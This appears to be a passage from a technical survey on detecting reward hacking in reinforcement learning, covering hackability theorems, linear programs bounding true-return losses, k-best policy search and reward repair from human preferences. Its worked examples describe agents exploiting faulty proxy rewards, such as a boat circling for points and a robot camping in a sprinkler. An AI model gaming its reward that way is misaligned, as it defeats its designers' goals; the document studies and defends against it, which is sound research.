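Theorem 1 reduces the question for stochastic policies to a check for equivalence, which a tester can make without listing any policies. The tester takes an agent that chooses every action with equal probability and computes, for each state and action, how much the agent gains or loses by taking that action once and then returning to random choices. In the 5×5 grid, the tester solves 20 linear equations under each reward and compares two lists of 80 numbers. Two non-trivial rewards are equivalent over all stochastic policies exactly when one list is a positive multiple of the other.

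The check works because, if the lists match, no single action is better or worse than random under the combined reward R₂ − cR₁. Every policy then has the same return under that reward, so J₂ equals c times J₁ plus a constant. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a potential-based bonus therefore passes the check, and every other change fails it.

In the boat race, circling once gains 0.45 under the proxy and loses 0.45 under the true reward, and finishing does the opposite. The lists match only if c is −1, so the true reward ranks every pair of policies in the opposite order from the proxy.

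*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives another proof of Theorem 1 that leads to the same kind of local check. At each policy, the check compares the directions in which small changes to the action probabilities raise each return fastest. If the directions differ at any policy, a small step from that policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they agree at every policy, the rewards are equivalent. The proof does not rely on linearity, so it also covers two different models of the environment under one reward.

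In practice, two rewards are nearly always hackable. For example, they are hackable if the reward being tested penalises a pit by 10 and the designer wants a penalty of 10.01. The tester therefore learns little about how much a fault matters from a yes-or-no answer over stochastic policies, and has to work out how large the harm can be and which behaviours cause it.

Matching the optimum is much easier. Skalse and colleagues show that any policy is optimal under some reward, for example one that gives 0 for the actions the policy takes and −1 for all others. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal policy under that reward. A designer who knows exactly what behaviour they want can always write a reward that makes it optimal, but that reward will usually misrank other policies.

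### Finite sets of policies

The prospects are better when the tester considers a finite list of policies, because every reward function then has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it (Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues). A small environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so the theorem applies to them.

We can find such a partner by gradually changing R₁'s numbers until every one has the opposite sign. This eventually reverses every strict preference, and because returns change continuously, each preference must become a tie before it reverses. The reward at the first new tie has at least one tie where R₁ had a preference, and it has reversed none of R₁'s preferences, so it is unhackable with respect to R₁ but not equivalent to it.

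The method fails if the first new tie makes all the policies tie at once. The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts, and two points always lie on a line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the theorem by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one straight line. This takes at least three policies, and it makes the set of trivial rewards too thin to block the path from R₁ to its negative. The path can go around them, as it could go around a wire stretched across a room.

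The boat race shows that the condition matters. If x is the visit count for circling, the visit count for finishing is 1 − 0.1x, so every policy lies on one line. The proxy return is 5 + 0.5x and the true return is 5 − 0.5x. Under any other reward, the boat's return must also rise with x, fall with x or stay constant. However few policies the tester lists, that reward therefore ranks every pair as the proxy does, ranks every pair the opposite way, or is trivial.

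On an infinite policy set that contains no open set, a pair of rewards may or may not be hackable. Suppose policies A, B and C have true returns of 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy changes only C's return, raising it to 1 so that C ties with B. If the set contains A and all the mixtures of B and C, the proxy is a simplification, because it gives all those mixtures the same return, which is lower than A's. If the set instead contains B and all the mixtures of A and C, the pair is hackable. A policy that follows A 40% of the time and C otherwise has a true return of 0.8, below B's, and a proxy return of 1.4, above B's.

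### Four policies in two states

Skalse and colleagues work through an environment small enough to list every possible ranking of its deterministic policies. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. Action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 leads to state 1, from wherever the agent is. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies: always go to 0, always go to 1, stay put, and switch state at every step. Writing R(s, a) for the reward for action a in state s, their returns are

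J(to 0) = 1.5 R(0,0) + 0.5 R(1,0)

J(to 1) = 0.5 R(0,1) + 1.5 R(1,1)

J(stay) = R(0,0) + R(1,1)

J(switch) = R(0,1) + R(1,0)

Four policies can be ranked from worst to best in 24 ways, but only 12 of these rankings come from any reward function. The formulas show why. Whatever the four rewards are,

J(to 0) + J(to 1) = 1.5 J(stay) + 0.5 J(switch)

No reward can make staying and switching the two worst policies, for example, because the right-hand side would then be smaller than the left. By the equation, the four visit-count points lie in one plane, at the corners of a four-sided figure. Only the direction in which the reward rises across this plane affects the ranking. As that direction turns through a full circle, each of the six pairs of policies ties twice, at opposite directions. Because no two of the lines that join the points are parallel, the 12 ties occur at different directions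 and separate 12 rankings. Half a turn gives the following six, and the other half gives the same six reversed.

| Ranking, worst to best | Pair that ties before the next ranking |
|---|---|
| switch, to 0, to 1, stay | to 1 and stay |
| switch, to 0, stay, to 1 | switch and to 0 |
| to 0, switch, stay, to 1 | switch and stay |
| to 0, stay, switch, to 1 | switch and to 1 |
| to 0, stay, to 1, switch | to 0 and stay |
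| stay, to 0, to 1, switch | to 0 and to 1 |

Each ranking lies between two ties, so it has exactly two non-trivial simplifications. In the fifth ranking, the designer can merge "to 0" with "stay" or "to 1" with "switch". Setting R(0,0) = 0, R(0,1) = 3, R(1,0) = 2 and R(1,1) = 1 gives the first merge, with returns of 1 for "to 0" and "stay", 3 for "to 1" and 5 for "switch". No reward merges the middle pair, "stay" and "to 1", while keeping the rest of the order. If any three policies tie, the fourth ties too.

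### When a reward can be simplified

Theorem 3 gives a test for whether a reward has any non-trivial simplification on a finite set of policies. The tester sorts the policies into groups that tie under the reward. Within each group, the visit counts differ in certain directions. Let k be the number of independent directions over all the groups together, and let d be the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains every policy's visit counts (1 for a line, 2 for a plane). A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when

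k ≤ d − 2

A simplification has to keep all the existing ties, and each independent direction of ties removes one independent way of changing the reward, leaving d − k. One of these is multiplying the whole reward by a constant, which creates no new ties unless it makes the reward trivial. A nontrivial simplification therefore requires d − k to be at least 2.

In the two-state environment, d is 2. A ranking can be simplified if it has no ties (k = 0) but not if it has one tie (k = 1), which agrees with the finding that further merging makes everything tie.

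Skalse and colleagues instead define the dimension as the number of linearly independent vectors, which is 3 for the four policies because the plane does not pass through the origin. The test would then wrongly allow a ranking with one tie to be simplified further. Their related corollary, that a reward can be simplified whenever all its policies have different returns, also holds only if the visit counts do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, the only possible simplification is to make their returns equal, which makes the reward trivial.

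For the cleaning robot, the list of cleaned rooms can replace visit counts, because each return is a sum over rooms. The eight policies are the corners of a cube, so d is 3. The reward [1, 1.5, 2] has no ties, so it passes the test. Under [1, 1, 1], the three policies that clean a single room tie, which gives k = 2, so this reward has no non-trivial simplification. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable with respect to [1, 1, 1], but it breaks the tie between cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen.

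One merger can force others. If the owner stops caring about the attic whenever the other two rooms are clean, the attic's value must be 0, because the return is the sum of the rooms' values. Every pair of policies that differ only in the attic then ties, which reduces the cube to a square.

### Listing rankings and comparing two rewards

Skalse and colleagues released software that does this enumeration, and they produced their results on a personal laptop. Given an environment and a set of policies, the program lists every ranking of those policies that some reward function can produce. For a chosen ranking, it lists all the non-trivial simplifications, with reward functions that produce them. A designer could use it to look for a simpler reward that is still safe for a fixed set of policies.

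The number of candidate rankings grows from 24 for four policies to 40,320 for eight, but only a few of them may be possible. If every room has a positive value, only 12 of the 40,320 rankings without ties can occur for the cleaning robot. The three rooms can be ordered by value in six ways, and each order allows two rankings, depending on whether the best room is worth more than the other two together.

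Comparing two given rewards takes much less work. The tester computes both returns for every policy and sorts the policies by proxy return. Going up the list, the tester tracks the highest true return among policies with a strictly lower proxy return. If a later policy has a lower true return than this, the pair of rewards is hackable. The largest such shortfall is the most the true return can fall when the agent switches to a policy with a higher proxy return, and the tester can find the two policies involved in the same pass. For the cleaning robot, the largest fall is half a point, when it switches from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and the bedroom.

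This works for a finite list, but for stochastic policies the tester needs the full set of achievable pairs of returns, which the next section computes.

### Is the definition too strict?

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that requiring a proxy to be unhackable is "clearly too restrictive", because the proxy would have to match the true reward up to scaling, and hardly any realistic proxy does. They also argue that a definition of reward hacking should separate reasonable proxies from rewards that were never proxies at all. For example, an agent that maximizes the negative of the true reward does badly, but few people would call this reward hacking.

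Skalse and colleagues accept part of the criticism. Their main concern is that the definition is symmetric, so it counts a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return as evidence against the proxy, even if training would never find that policy. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Simple policies of this kind matter, because an agent may pass through them early in training and lead the designer to trust the proxy before the true return falls. The cleaning robot's kitchen-only policy is one of these.

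They suggest two ways to relax the definition. A tester could ignore pairs whose true returns differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of half a point, the cleaning robot example would no longer count as hackable. Alternatively, the tester could count the misranked pairs (1 of 28 for the robot) and weight them by how likely they are to come up in training, which requires assumptions about training. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which studies planning with an imperfect model of the environment, also uses a tolerance and requires both returns to differ by more than ε.

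Even under the strict version, a reward for a narrow task and a reward that expresses everything the designer cares about will almost never be equivalent, so they are hackable over stochastic policies. Skalse and colleagues infer that designers have to limit the set of policies, limit the amount of optimization, or avoid reward maximization. They also recommend validating any policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it. They caution against strong conclusions because the theorem does not establish that harm is likely in a particular case.

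### Comparing the optimum with a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy, which represents the ordinary behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the reward. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if some policy that maximizes it has a lower true return than the base policy.

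An exact planner can decide this directly. The tester finds the policies that are optimal under the proxy, takes the lowest true return among them, and compares it with the base policy's true return. The table below applies the tests to the examples so far, assuming a base policy that does the task reasonably well.

| Reward in the code | Reward the designer wants | Hackable on deterministic policies | Hackable on all policies | A proxy optimum is worse than the base policy |
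|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 1 point per room | 1, 1.5 and 3 points | yes | yes | no |
| Grid, pit −10 | pit −100 | no | yes | no |
| Grid, pit +5 | pit −10 | yes | yes | no |
| Grid, pit +20 | pit −10 | yes | yes | yes |
| Boat race, 1 point per block | 0 points per block | yes | yes | yes |

Only the last two cases have an optimum that a designer would reject, and only the final column separates them from the others. But that column also shows no problem with the +5 pit case, in which all ten of Jueng's trained agents ended in a pit.

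Laidlaw and colleagues tried their definition in five environments, including a gridworld from Leike and colleagues in which a robot waters tomatoes. The robot also earns proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered to it. In every environment the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and the correlation broke down when the researchers trained an agent on the proxy. In the tomato world the median true reward fell from 5.86 for the base policy to 2.35 for the agent trained on the proxy.

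They also proved a lower bound on how much the true return changes when an agent moves away from the base policy:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Here r is the correlation, and each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy. The gains are returns multiplied by 1 − γ, which turns them into averages per step. χ² measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. A high proxy gain is therefore reassuring only if the agent still visits roughly the same states and actions as the base policy.

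In the boat race, the true return can fall sharply even though the proxy and true rewards are highly correlated. Suppose the base policy is the boat that tosses a fair coin, and count the time after finishing as steps with zero reward. The correlation is then 0.98, both standard deviations are 1.44, and χ² for circling forever is 10. Circling raises the proxy return by 4.55 points and lowers the true return by the same amount, close to the maximum fall of 4.59 that the bound allows. The boat loses its whole true return because it spends all its time on an action that made up only 9% of the base policy's visits.

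The original definition also applies to very small sets of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses just two, the proxy-optimal policy and a reference policy. The pair of rewards is then hackable only if they strictly disagree about which policy is better. This test gives nearly the same answer as the base-policy test, without requiring any correlation.

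### Judging each change of policy

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) also defines reward hacking for a single step of training. An update from one policy to another induces reward hacking if it raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The paper describes this as complementary to the definition by Skalse and colleagues, which concerns the reward functions and not any particular training run.

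If two rewards are unhackable on a set of policies, no update within the set can induce hacking. If they are hackable, at least one update would induce it, but training may never make that update. For the cleaning robot, switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom induces hacking, but switching to cleaning all three rooms does not.

In one of Opryshko and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent has to push a box upwards, and a cell at the bottom gives a spurious 5 points. In one layout, the highest-reward way to collect these points is to move the box down repeatedly. In another, the agent can collect them without interfering with the box, so learning to do so is harmless.

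In a small environment, a tester can save copies of the policy at intervals during training and compute the exact proxy and true returns of each. Comparing the copies shows which updates raised the proxy return while lowering the true return. With the +5 pit, switching from pacing between empty cells to walking into the nearest pit counts as reward hacking under this definition, even though the planner, given the same reward, goes to the goal.

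## From the best exploit to the whole set

As earlier examples showed, one run of an exact planner can miss exploits that tie with the policy it reports or score below it.

In the cleaning robot example, ties can hide an exploit. Suppose each room is worth 1 point to the owner, but the proxy reward, [1, 0, 0], counts only the attic. The four policies that clean the attic all have a proxy return of 1, but their true returns are 1, 2, 2 and 3, depending on how many of the other two rooms the robot cleans. Planning software often breaks a tie by taking the first action in its list. If "skip the room" comes before "clean the room", the planner reports a policy that leaves two rooms dirty. In the reverse order, it reports a policy that cleans the whole house, and a tester who reads only that policy will approve the reward. The second solve over the tied actions, described earlier, gives a true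 return of 1 in either order.

That second solve does not help when a higher-scoring exploit masks another, as the +20 upper pit masked the +15 lower pit in the 5×5 grid.

### Patch and replan

The simplest way to find more exploits is to correct the reward and solve again. The tester needs the transition table, the reward code, and either a true reward or a person who can judge behaviour. In each round, they solve the environment, look for steps where the best policy receives more reward than it should, and lower the reward for those steps. The process stops when the best policies no longer receive undeserved reward. It produces a corrected reward and a list of exploits in descending order of proxy return.

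The grid with two faulty pits takes three solves of at most nine sweeps each. The first solve finds the upper pit at 16.86. After the tester resets that pit to −10, the second finds the lower pit at 12.58. After the tester resets the lower pit, the third goes to the goal for 6.38. Each correction fixes at least one of the 80 rows in the table, so the process needs at most 80 corrections.

If the proxy reward for a step is never lower than the true reward, the final policy is optimal under the true reward. Every step it takes now carries its true reward, so its true return equals its proxy return. No other policy has a higher proxy return, and every other policy's true return is at most its proxy return, so none has a higher true return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* calls rewards of this kind overly optimistic and argues that they account for most of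 the cases in Krakovna and colleagues' catalogue.

The method can fail when the reward is too low somewhere. If a sign error gives the goal −10 instead of +10, going to the goal returns −7.59, so the planner chooses to move back and forth between empty cells for a return of −2. The tester finds nothing to lower, because each of those steps has its correct reward of −0.1, but the best return under the true reward is 6.38. The tester therefore has to check the final policy for undeserved reward and also compare it with the best policy under the true reward.

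The size of each correction also matters. If the tester sets a faulty pit to 0, the planner goes to the goal and the process stops. But walking into that pit now returns −0.29, still more than pacing does, although the designer would much prefer an agent that paces.

### Ranking the best policies

A tester could instead leave the reward alone and ask for the best policy, the second best, the third best and so on. *Finding the K best policies in a finite-horizon Markov decision process* (Nielsen and Kristensen, 2006) gives an algorithm that ranks the first K policies in environments with a fixed number of steps. The algorithm represents the environment as a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join a state to several possible next states. The best policy is the lowest-weight path through the network. The network has one node for each state at each time, so it cannot contain loops.

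*Finding Best k Policies* (Dai and Goldsmith, 2009) shows how to list the k best policies in environments where the agent can return to an earlier state. Dai and Goldsmith wanted to give a planner's user some choice. An optimal plan for a Mars rover, for example, may run close to a danger that the model leaves out, and a slightly worse plan may avoid it. A tester can search the same list for policies that score well but behave badly.

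The next policy in the list must differ from every earlier one in at least one state. Their simpler algorithm tries every combination of states where these differences could be and solves the environment once for each combination. In the 5×5 grid, that takes 20 solves for the second-best policy, 400 for the third and 8,000 for the fourth.

The faster algorithm uses a theorem that each non-optimal policy in the list differs from some better policy in exactly one state. This is true because any non-optimal policy can be improved by changing its action in some single state. The better policy must already be on the list, so the planner can extend the list by scoring only the policies one change away from those it has found. In the grid, each policy has 60 such neighbours (20 cells with three other actions each), and scoring one means solving 20 linear equations.

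On a problem with 10,000 states, the faster algorithm found the four best policies in 196 seconds. Dai and Goldsmith estimated that the simple algorithm would need about 10 billion seconds. They also ran the faster algorithm on six problems to find up to 100 policies, and the time rose in proportion to the number of policies.

But such a list is a poor way to find a masked exploit, because most of its entries are near-copies. In problems with up to 21,371 states, the hundred best policies each differed from the optimal one in fewer than 20 states. The algorithm also counts two policies as different when they disagree only in cells that the agent never reaches. In the grid with two faulty pits, each of the two four-step routes to the upper pit fixes the action in four cells and leaves 16 free, which gives 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, policies per route. Longer routes to the upper pit also outscore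 routes to the lower one, so about 9.1 billion policies come before the first that enters the lower pit.

### Every policy within ε of the best

Listing routes instead of whole policies avoids these copies. Value iteration already supplies the loss L(s, a) from taking an action once and behaving optimally afterwards. A policy's total shortfall is then

J* − J(π) = Σ F(s, a) × L(s, a), summed over all states and actions,

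where J* is the highest possible proxy return. In the boat race, finishing has a loss of 5 and circling has a loss of 0. The coin-tossing boat has a visit count of 0.909 for finishing, so its shortfall is 4.55, which is the difference between 10 and 5.45.

The tester chooses ε and searches outwards from the start, adding up the discounted losses along each route. When the sum exceeds ε, the search abandons that route and all its continuations. In a grid without chance moves, it can also drop any route that returns to an earlier cell, since a deterministic policy that revisits a cell loops forever.

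With ε set to 4.3, the search on the grid with two faulty pits finds only seven routes.

| Destination | Steps | Number of routes | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper pit | 4 | 2 | 16.86 |
| Upper pit | 6 | 2 | 15.02 |
| Upper pit | 8 | 1 | 13.36 |
| Lower pit | 4 | 2 | 12.58 |

On one lower-pit route, stepping down from the start has a loss of 1.84, and stepping into the lower pit three moves later has a discounted loss of 2.45. The sum is 4.29, so a search with an ε of 4.2 would have missed this exploit. But the number of routes grows quickly with ε and board size, which limits how far the tester can raise ε.

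Listing the near-optimal actions in each state, without listing every policy that combines them, takes less computation. *Data-Driven Ranges of Near-Optimal Actions for Finite Markov Decision Processes* presents a simulation-based algorithm for this, intended for decisions such as medical treatment, where a doctor may prefer an option that is not statistically different from the best one. A policy built from such actions may not itself be near-optimal, because small losses add up. In the unedited grid, bumping into the wall once at the start loses only 0.42, but an agent that does it forever falls 8.38 short of the optimum.

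The search also lists only deterministic policies. Infinitely many stochastic policies lie within any ε of the best, so no list can contain them all, but the tester can still find the worst of them directly.

### The worst true return at a given proxy return

Because both returns are linear in visit counts, finding the worst policy is a linear program, a standard optimization problem in which the objective and all the conditions are linear. The unknowns are the visit counts themselves, 80 of them in the grid. The tester requires a proxy return of at least c and asks for the lowest true return:

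minimize Σ R_true(s, a) F(s, a), subject to

1. Σₐ F(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ T(s′, a′, s) F(s′, a′) for every state s, where the second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′
2. Σ R_proxy(s, a) F(s, a) ≥ c
3. F(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

Here μ(s) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others. Condition 1 ensures that the numbers are possible visit counts, since the agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives there. For the coin-tossing boat, the left side is 0.909 + 0.909 = 1.82. The right side is 1 for the start plus 0.9 × 0.909 for the times the boat circles and stays on the course, which is also 1.82. After solving the program, the tester recovers the policy by dividing each F(s, a) by the total for its state.

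Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), a book on problems with several costs or rewards, sets out this theory. It describes the set of achievable visit counts, which Altman calls occupation measures, and reduces the control problem to a linear program. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) treats a more general form of the problem, in which the agent maximizes one discounted reward while several others must satisfy inequalities. These constraints are usually used to keep an agent safe or within a budget, but a tester can use them to find how bad a high-scoring agent can be.

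For the 5×5 grid, the program has 80 unknowns and 21 conditions, plus the requirement that no count be negative, so any general-purpose solver can handle it. With the faulty pit reward of +5, the program gives the following results.

| Required proxy return | Shortfall from the best | Chance of ending in the pit | Worst true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.38 | 0 | 0% | 6.38 |
| 6.28 | 0.1 | 4% | 5.74 |
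| 5.88 | 0.5 | 21% | 3.18 |
| 5.38 | 1 | 42% | −0.03 |
| 4.38 | 2 | 84% | −6.43 |
| 4.00 | 2.38 | 100% | −8.86 |

This reward passes a test of its optimal policy, but the table shows that it leaves little room for error. Each point of proxy return the agent fails to collect can reduce true return by 6.4 points, and an agent 1.31 points short of the best proxy return may already be worse than one that paces forever. All ten of Jueng's trained agents went to a pit, where the highest return they could get was the one in the table's last row.

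The worst policies need to act at random in at most one cell, because a linear program always has a best solution with no more non-zero unknowns than conditions, not counting non-negativity. Here there are 21 such conditions for 20 cells. For example, the agent can walk along the top row and toss a weighted coin in the cell above the pit to decide whether to step in or carry on to the goal. Another of Altman's papers, *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, presents a linear program for agents that toss the coin only once, at the outset, and then follow a deterministic policy.

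### The achievable set

The achievable set contains every pair of proxy return and true return that some policy attains. Solving the program for every value of c, once for the lowest true return and once for the highest, traces its boundary. For the grid with both pits at +20, simple algebra gives the whole set.

Every episode ends in the goal, ends in a pit or never ends. Let g be the expected value of 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ over episodes that reach the goal in n steps, counting all others as 0, and let p be the same quantity for the pits. By the formula for the return of a route,

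proxy return = 12g + 22p − 2

true return = 12g − 8p − 2

The agent needs at least eight steps to reach the goal and four to reach a pit. If it always takes the shortest route to the goal, g is 0.698 and p is 0. If it always takes the shortest route to a pit, p is 0.857 and g is 0. If it never finishes, both are 0. The achievable set of (g, p) pairs is the triangle with these three points as its corners.

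| Corner | Behaviour | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | shortest route to the goal | 6.38 | 6.38 |
| B | shortest route to a pit | 16.86 | −8.86 |
| C | never finish | −2 | −2 |

Every point inside the triangle corresponds to some randomized policy. An agent that goes to the goal half the time and to the nearest pit the other half is midway along the edge from A to B, at (11.62, −1.24). Along that edge, true return falls by 1.45 points for each extra point of proxy return.

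Most environments are too complicated for this algebra, but value iteration can find the corners. The tester weights the proxy by w and the true reward by 1 − w, adds them, and solves the environment for the combined reward. In the grid, this is the original reward with a pit reward of 30w − 10. The pit is optimal when that number exceeds 7.774, the threshold found earlier, so the optimum switches from A to B at a weight of about 0.59. The pit would remain optimal even if the designer replaced 40% of the faulty reward with the true one.

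Weights between 0 and 1 find only the corners where one return can't rise without lowering the other. To find the rest, the tester also needs negative weights. For example, giving the proxy a weight of −1 and the true reward a weight of 0 finds corner C. For any two corners found so far, the tester chooses the weights that give them equal scores and solves again. If another policy scores higher, it lies at a new corner. If not, the line between the two corners is an edge. The triangle takes six solves, three to find the corners and three to confirm the edges.

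*Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) gives an algorithm that lists every efficient deterministic policy in environments with a fixed number of steps. A policy is efficient if no other policy does at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. A tester could run the algorithm on the proxy reward and the negative of the true reward. The efficient policies would then be the exploits with the lowest true return at each level of proxy return.

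The rightmost points of the achievable set are the proxy-optimal policies, and a vertical strip of width ε at the right-hand end contains all the near-optimal ones. Two rewards are hackable if one point in the set is lower and farther to the right than another. If the rewards are equivalent, the set is a single rising line or curve, so no such pair exists.

The tester can also measure the possible harm by applying the earlier check for finite lists to the achievable set. When proxy return rises, true return can fall by at most the largest gap between the highest true return at one proxy return and the lowest true return at any higher proxy return. Dividing this gap by the range of possible true returns removes the units.

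| Reward in the code | Reward the designer wants | Largest fall in true return | Share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, pit −10 | pit −10.01 | 0.005 | 0.03% |
| Robot, 1 point per room | 1, 1.5 and 3 points | 2 | 36% |
| Grid, pit −10 | pit −100 | 42.43 | 46% |
| Grid, pit +5 | pit −10 | 12.86 | 84% |
| Boat race, 1 point per block | 0 points per block | 5 | 100% |
| Grid, pit +20 | pit −10 | 15.24 | 100% |

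The robot's proxy reward looks worse once random behaviour is allowed. Among deterministic policies, a switch that raised the proxy lowered the true reward by at most half a point. But suppose the robot cleans only the kitchen, and one time in a hundred cleans nothing. If it then switches to cleaning only the attic, it gains 0.01 on the proxy and loses 1.97 on the true reward.

The +5 pit, which looked harmless in the comparison with a base policy, scores 84% on this measure. An agent that takes 15 steps to reach the goal returns 3.85 under both rewards. Switching to the nearest pit raises its proxy return to 4.00 and lowers its true return to −8.86. An early version of a policy could easily be that slow, so this measure gives a better warning of what happened to Jueng's agents. However, it doesn't show how likely the switch is, and a designer would want to know which policy the drop in true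 return starts from as well as how large it is. With the pit penalty of 100, the largest drop starts from an agent that paces forever.

### When nobody has written down the true reward

When a person has to judge the policies, the planner should find high-scoring ones that differ from one another, so that the person reviews each kind of behaviour only once. Visit counts are a natural way to group the policies, because two policies with similar visit counts do similar things about equally often.

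Grouping routes by raw visit counts can put routes that exploit different faults together. Among the seven routes in the grid with two faulty pits, one of the six-step routes to the upper pit goes down the left side of the board first and shares its first three moves with a route to the lower pit. The visit counts of these two routes differ by a total of 3.3, while those of the six-step route and a four-step route to the same pit differ by 7.5. A clustering program would therefore group the six-step route with the route to the lower pit.

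Multiplying each visit count by its proxy reward before comparing works better, because it groups policies by where their points come from. All five routes to the upper pit get nearly all their points from that pit, and the same is true of the two routes to the lower pit. The person then reads two descriptions instead of seven, and both identify the faulty line in the code.

A reference policy can help a tester decide which group to read first. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) treats the true reward as hidden and builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' idea of a proxy that correlates with it under ordinary behaviour. They also proposed a training method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, which subtracts a penalty from the proxy return. The penalty grows as the agent's visit counts move away from those of the reference policy, and it is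 larger when the assumed correlation is weaker. A tester can use the same distance to sort the groups, starting with policies that score high by doing something the reference policy rarely does. This is less useful when the reference policy is poor, because a policy that does better on the true reward would also be far from it.

### Repairing a reward from preferences

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates patch and replan for cases where a person can compare behaviours but cannot write down the true reward. The procedure starts from the designer's proxy and adds a learned correction for each step. In every round, the researchers train an agent on the current reward, collect comparisons between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and update the correction.

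When the person prefers one run but the proxy scores the other higher, the procedure could raise the reward for the preferred run or lower it for the other. The researchers favour lowering it. When the proxy already ranks the runs as the person does, they keep the correction close to zero. Both choices suit rewards that are too high, but their influence fades as evidence accumulates, so the procedure can also correct rewards that are too low.

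A small example shows why the comparisons should involve the highest-scoring policy. An agent chooses once among n options. The reward code scores a bad option highest and the truly best option second, while the reference policy picks a mediocre option that is better than the bad one. One comparison between the bad option and the reference policy's choice lowers the bad option's score, leaving the best option with the highest score. Comparing options at random would take n/2 comparisons on average to reach the bad option.

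In another example, the same procedure gets stuck. After the first correction, the agent picks an option that is better than the reference. The reward then matches the person's judgment, so the correction stops changing, although an even better option exists. Hand-made patches fail to fix the sign error at the goal for the same reason, because the agent never visits the part of the environment that the reward undervalues. The researchers also describe a version that explores further by comparing policies the data has not ruled out. They left it out of their experiments in larger environments, where they call it intractable.

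They prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. The proof assumes error-free comparisons and a policy that is exactly optimal for the repaired reward. An exact planner would meet the second assumption, but a trained agent may not.

The experiments covered pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and the tomato-watering gridworld. Simulated judges stood in for people, comparing runs by the true reward with some random error. After two updates, the repaired reward produced better agents than every alternative in three environments and matched the best alternative in traffic. Each result is an average of only three training runs. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse, so some faults had survived the repair.

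The gridworld is small enough to show why the alternatives failed. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. One alternative ignored the designer's proxy and learned a reward from preferences alone. In many of its 1,800 comparisons, the better run visited more tomato cells, and the method learned to reward the agent each time it entered one. The resulting agent stayed on a single tomato cell and collected the reward repeatedly. Every comparison was consistent with the intended task, but the data did not distinguish visiting many tomatoes from visiting one many times. An exact planner could have found that loop by computing the optimal policy for the learned reward.

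Another alternative corrected the proxy by comparing only its own agent's runs, without a reference policy. Under the original proxy, the agent went straight to the sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. Runs that passed more tomatoes on the way won the comparisons, so the correction raised the reward for those few cells. The agent kept returning to the same corner and never reached the tomatoes in the top half of the board.

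In the gridworld, the researchers had to start training from random behaviour, because when they started from the reference policy, as they did in the other environments, the agent did not exploit the sprinkler at all. A tester who had trained only that way would have passed a faulty reward. An exact planner avoids this problem because its result does not depend on a starting policy.

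## Building the state table, and searching trees when there is none

All the planning methods so far start from a finished transition table. A tester can write the 80 rows for the 5×5 grid by hand, but most environments exist only as code, so a program has to build the table by running that code.

### From code to table

The program uses a simulator that it can reset to any state, and it keeps a queue of states it has found but not yet explored.

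1. Put the starting state in the queue.
2. Take a state from the queue, try every action from it, and record each reward and next state as a row of the table.
3. Add a next state to the queue if it is new.
4. Stop when the queue is empty.

On the 5×5 grid, the program finds the cells in order of their distance from the start and stops after finding 23 states. The agent chooses an action in 20 of them, and the other three end the episode.

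The program has to decide correctly whether a state is new. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on software for analysing MDPs, gives the rule that two states may count as equal only if they represent the same situation, and that the comparison must consider everything relevant. Omitting a relevant detail, such as whether a robot is carrying something, merges situations that behave differently and makes the table wrong. Adding an irrelevant detail splits one situation into many. For example, a common Atari simulator stores the frame number in its saved states, so the same game position reached at frame 5 and at frame 6 counts as two states (*Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games*, 2021).

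A variable that can grow forever, such as a counter, keeps the queue from emptying, so the tutorial's software stops at a size limit the user sets. If it hits that limit, the tester has only part of the table, and a better-scoring policy may depend on the missing part.

When moves depend on chance, the code must return every possible outcome with its probability. The tutorial's example is First Orchard, a children's board game in which players roll a die to pick fruit before a raven arrives. A roll leads to one new state for each face of the die, and the player has a choice only when the die shows a basket. The full game has 22,469 states. A smaller version, with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a shorter path for the raven, has 90.

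### A cleaning robot with 3,650 states

The environment in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* is small enough to enumerate, although its author, Hilda Osei, did not do so. A robot moves on a 5×5 grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. Its six actions are four moves, vacuuming and covering. Vacuuming picks up dirt from the robot's cell or, if the robot is on the bin, drops in the piece the robot is carrying. The robot can carry only one piece at a time, and an episode lasts 40 steps.

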